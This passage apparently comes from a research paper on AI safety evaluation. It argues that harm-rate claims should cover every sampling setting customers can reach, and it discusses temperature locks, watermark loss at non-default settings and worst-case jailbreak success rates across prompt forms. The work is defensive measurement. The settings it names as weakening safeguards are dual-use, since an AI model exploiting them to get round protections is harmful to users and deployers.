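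Limiting each request to one response does not limit the total number of draws, because a customer can send the same request many times. Sending it 100 times is as likely to leak a forgotten fact as asking for 100 responses in a single request. A claim about repeated sampling should therefore cover all the attempts a user can make.

### Matching the claim to who has control

If a developer fixes a setting for everyone, a point claim at that value is enough for that setting. But fixing temperature at 1 does not justify a point claim about reasoning effort if customers can still change the reasoning effort.

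A claim about average harm suits harm that happens in ordinary use, when deployers choose settings for cost or quality. An API provider can use its request logs to estimate how much weight each setting should get in the average. If 10% of requests run at T = 1 in the invented example, the average harm rate is 3.6% with A and 8.2% with B. A is better for most users, but the minority at T = 1 would face a harm rate of 18% with A, compared with 10% with B. The provider should therefore report results for sizeable groups separately.

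Ordinary usage is a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a harmful answer and can choose the temperature will try the values that work best, however rarely other people use them. The relevant claim is about the largest harm remaining over K, including harm from repeated attempts.

Because the provider controls the server, it could also use intervention A for requests at T = 0 and B for requests at T = 1, which would give harm rates of 2% and 10%. It would have to test the whole arrangement, including conversations in which the temperature changes.

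Deployers who tune the strength themselves can use a frontier claim to see which intervention is safer at the level of usefulness they need, but the claim doesn't establish that the intervention is safe at that level. The result also depends on how usefulness is measured. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapter looked better than refusal steering when the measure was over-refusal, but not when it was coding, and Raj's limit on losses in three tests did not protect performance in mathematics. A frontier also usually comes from one set of generation settings, so the safer intervention at a given level of usefulness may change if the deployer changes the temperature.

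### Locking a setting as a safety measure

Restricting a setting can reduce harm even if the developer adds no other intervention. The next table gives the largest remaining harm in the invented example under three policies.

| | Customer chooses T = 0 or 1 | Locked at T = 0 | Locked at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| A | 18% | 2% | 18% |
| B | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Locking the temperature at 0 reduces the worst case by 10 points without any intervention. Intervention A alone reduces it by 12 points, and A combined with the lock reduces it by 28. A is better than B when the temperature is locked at 0, but B is better when customers can choose the temperature, so a developer should decide whether customers can change settings before choosing an intervention.

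Locking the temperature at 1 does not lower the worst case in this example, yet 1 is a common value. According to an error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the model supports only the default temperature of 1. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* also strongly recommended 1, for reasoning performance rather than safety.

The main safety benefit of such a lock is that a developer can test exactly what customers will use. A developer who still tests with greedy decoding loses that benefit. With intervention A, the published harm rate would be 2%, but every customer would get a model with a rate of 18%.

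Anthropic's text watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as AI-generated, shows how locking sampling settings can protect a safeguard. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, text might not carry the watermark if the customer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Claude Opus 4.7 also has the watermark, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform* notes that this model rejects non-default sampling values, so customers can't lose the watermark by changing these settings.

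#### The cost to users

Locking sampling settings hurts even customers who have no interest in harmful output. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asks how to replace a temperature of 0 in tasks that need nearly repeatable output. A reply in the OpenAI thread explains that sampling settings help with classification, where the user wants the model's top choice rather than a random alternative. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how many people are affected.

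An upper limit on temperature would often inconvenience these users less than a fixed value. If harm rises with temperature, a developer could ban high temperatures and keep the low ones that classification needs. An upper limit isn't always the safest policy, because a little randomness can lower the harm rate. Developers should use the results of the sweep to decide where to set the limit.

Locking inference settings also makes outside testing harder. Researchers can no longer measure how temperature affects a model, or set a judge model's temperature to 0 to make its judgments less noisy. A provider could help by giving approved evaluators access to the locked settings and publishing its own results for those settings.

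### Is the worst case a fair standard?

A range claim is the strongest of the three claims about a single intervention, but it can be too strict or too easy, depending on K.

#### When K includes strength zero

If K includes strength zero, the smallest gain for any removable intervention is at most zero, because the gain at strength zero is always zero. The largest remaining harm is at least as high as the control's worst harm rate at the same generation settings. An excellent adapter and a useless one therefore both fail, and the result can't be used to choose between them.

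Google's adjustable filters are a real example. Customers can turn them off, and off is the default, so their smallest gain over all the documented thresholds is zero. A deployer who turns them on may still get a substantial benefit, so a minimum of zero doesn't mean the filters are useless.

Excluding only zero from K is not enough, because a strength of 0.001 may provide almost no protection. K needs a minimum strength high enough to give meaningful protection, and that minimum depends on the attack. AlphaSteer's results showed that a small cut in strength can remove most of the protection against one attack and almost none against another.

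One reason to keep strength zero in K is that an attacker who hosts the weights can remove an adapter, and a developer who ignores this would overstate the protection. But such an attacker can also retrain the model, so a sweep of settings would not establish safety against them even if the intervention could not be turned off. The control's harm rate gives a minimum estimate of what this attacker could achieve. A range claim with a minimum strength instead describes how well the intervention protects the users of a deployer who wants it to work.

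#### When the developer chooses K

Testing more operating points (a larger K) can only leave the worst result the same or make it worse, which rewards developers who test fewer. For example, a sweep of PreSafe that ended at temperature 0.7 would have missed the sharp rise in attack success above 0.8.

The choice of prompts can have an even larger effect. Chen and colleagues report each model's highest attack success rate over seven ways of presenting a harmful multiple-choice question. For Claude Sonnet 4, this rate on Chinese questions was 5.7% when people wrote them, 57.0% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did and 99.7% when GPT-5 did. The lowest and highest of these worst-case rates would lead to opposite conclusions about the model's safety.

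Klerings and colleagues make a range claim about eight grammatical forms of each harmful request. They measured the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries. Across 16 models, the worst form raised that share by 15 to 71 percentage points. More varied training data cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8%, which is strong evidence that the training helps across those forms. But each model ran with its own fixed generation settings, so the result is still a point claim with respect to temperature.

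#### Defining K by documented access

The best answer to both problems is to define K by the access that deployers have. For an API, K contains the combinations of settings that the documentation allows and the server accepts. A provider can still shrink K by locking a setting, but this restricts customers and may lead to complaints. Leaving a value out of a test has no such drawback for the provider, but it protects nobody because deployers can still use that value.

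Documentation doesn't always list which settings a model accepts. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, one OpenAI customer complains that when a request doesn't specify reasoning, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 does not, because their default reasoning efforts differ. Evaluators should send trial requests to check which settings work. Anthropic's API makes part of this checking easier because software can query which thinking modes each model accepts.

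A range claim needs a model version and a date, because K changes over time and the model behind a name can change too. In October 2026, Google began automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). A customer could keep every setting the same and still receive a model that the original claim did not cover.

With open weights, no server enforces limits on the settings, so a reasonable K covers the developer's recommended settings, the defaults of widely used serving programs and the precisions at which people commonly run the model. The defaults of other people's software are an important check because a developer could recommend an unrealistically narrow range.

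Developers should also report results for settings outside K, the supported range. A host needs to know if a temperature of 1.5 causes many harmful answers, even if that temperature is unsupported. Developers should list the harm rate with the intervention switched off on a separate line, so that readers can see it without every removable intervention counting as a failure.

### What official guidance and developers disclose

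Others can check and reproduce a point claim if they have a complete record of the settings, as in the checklist from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A range claim also needs the results of a sweep, because that record does not show what happens at other settings.

Developers already publish some of this information for capabilities. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's score on a coding test as 49.1% at "Xhigh" effort. The same row lists a medium-effort score for Gemini 4 Carbon and scores for two other models without stating their effort settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* plots performance across effort settings.

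Safety reporting could use the same format. If the main safety tables in the GPT-5.6 system card gave harm and over-refusal rates at each effort level, customers could see whether a cheaper setting is also less safe.

Anyone with API access can measure the remaining harm, H1, at the settings customers can use. Measuring the safety gain also requires the matched control, and providers rarely offer a model without its safety training or classifiers. A provider that wants others to verify its claims should therefore state the largest remaining harm and, if it also claims a gain, give independent evaluators access to the control.

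### What a safety claim should report

At a minimum, a developer should report:

- the model version, how users get access to it and the date of the test
- the type of claim, with the exact operating point, usage weights or set K
- who can change each setting, and whether the server accepts, rejects or ignores values outside K
- H0 and H1 at every tested operating point, with confidence intervals
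- the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the attacks
- over-refusal, ability and broken output at the same operating points
- the judge, its settings and how often it agrees with people
- the worst operating point and its result in a fresh test
- known failures outside K
- the harm rate with each removable intervention switched off, and with any fallback model switched on
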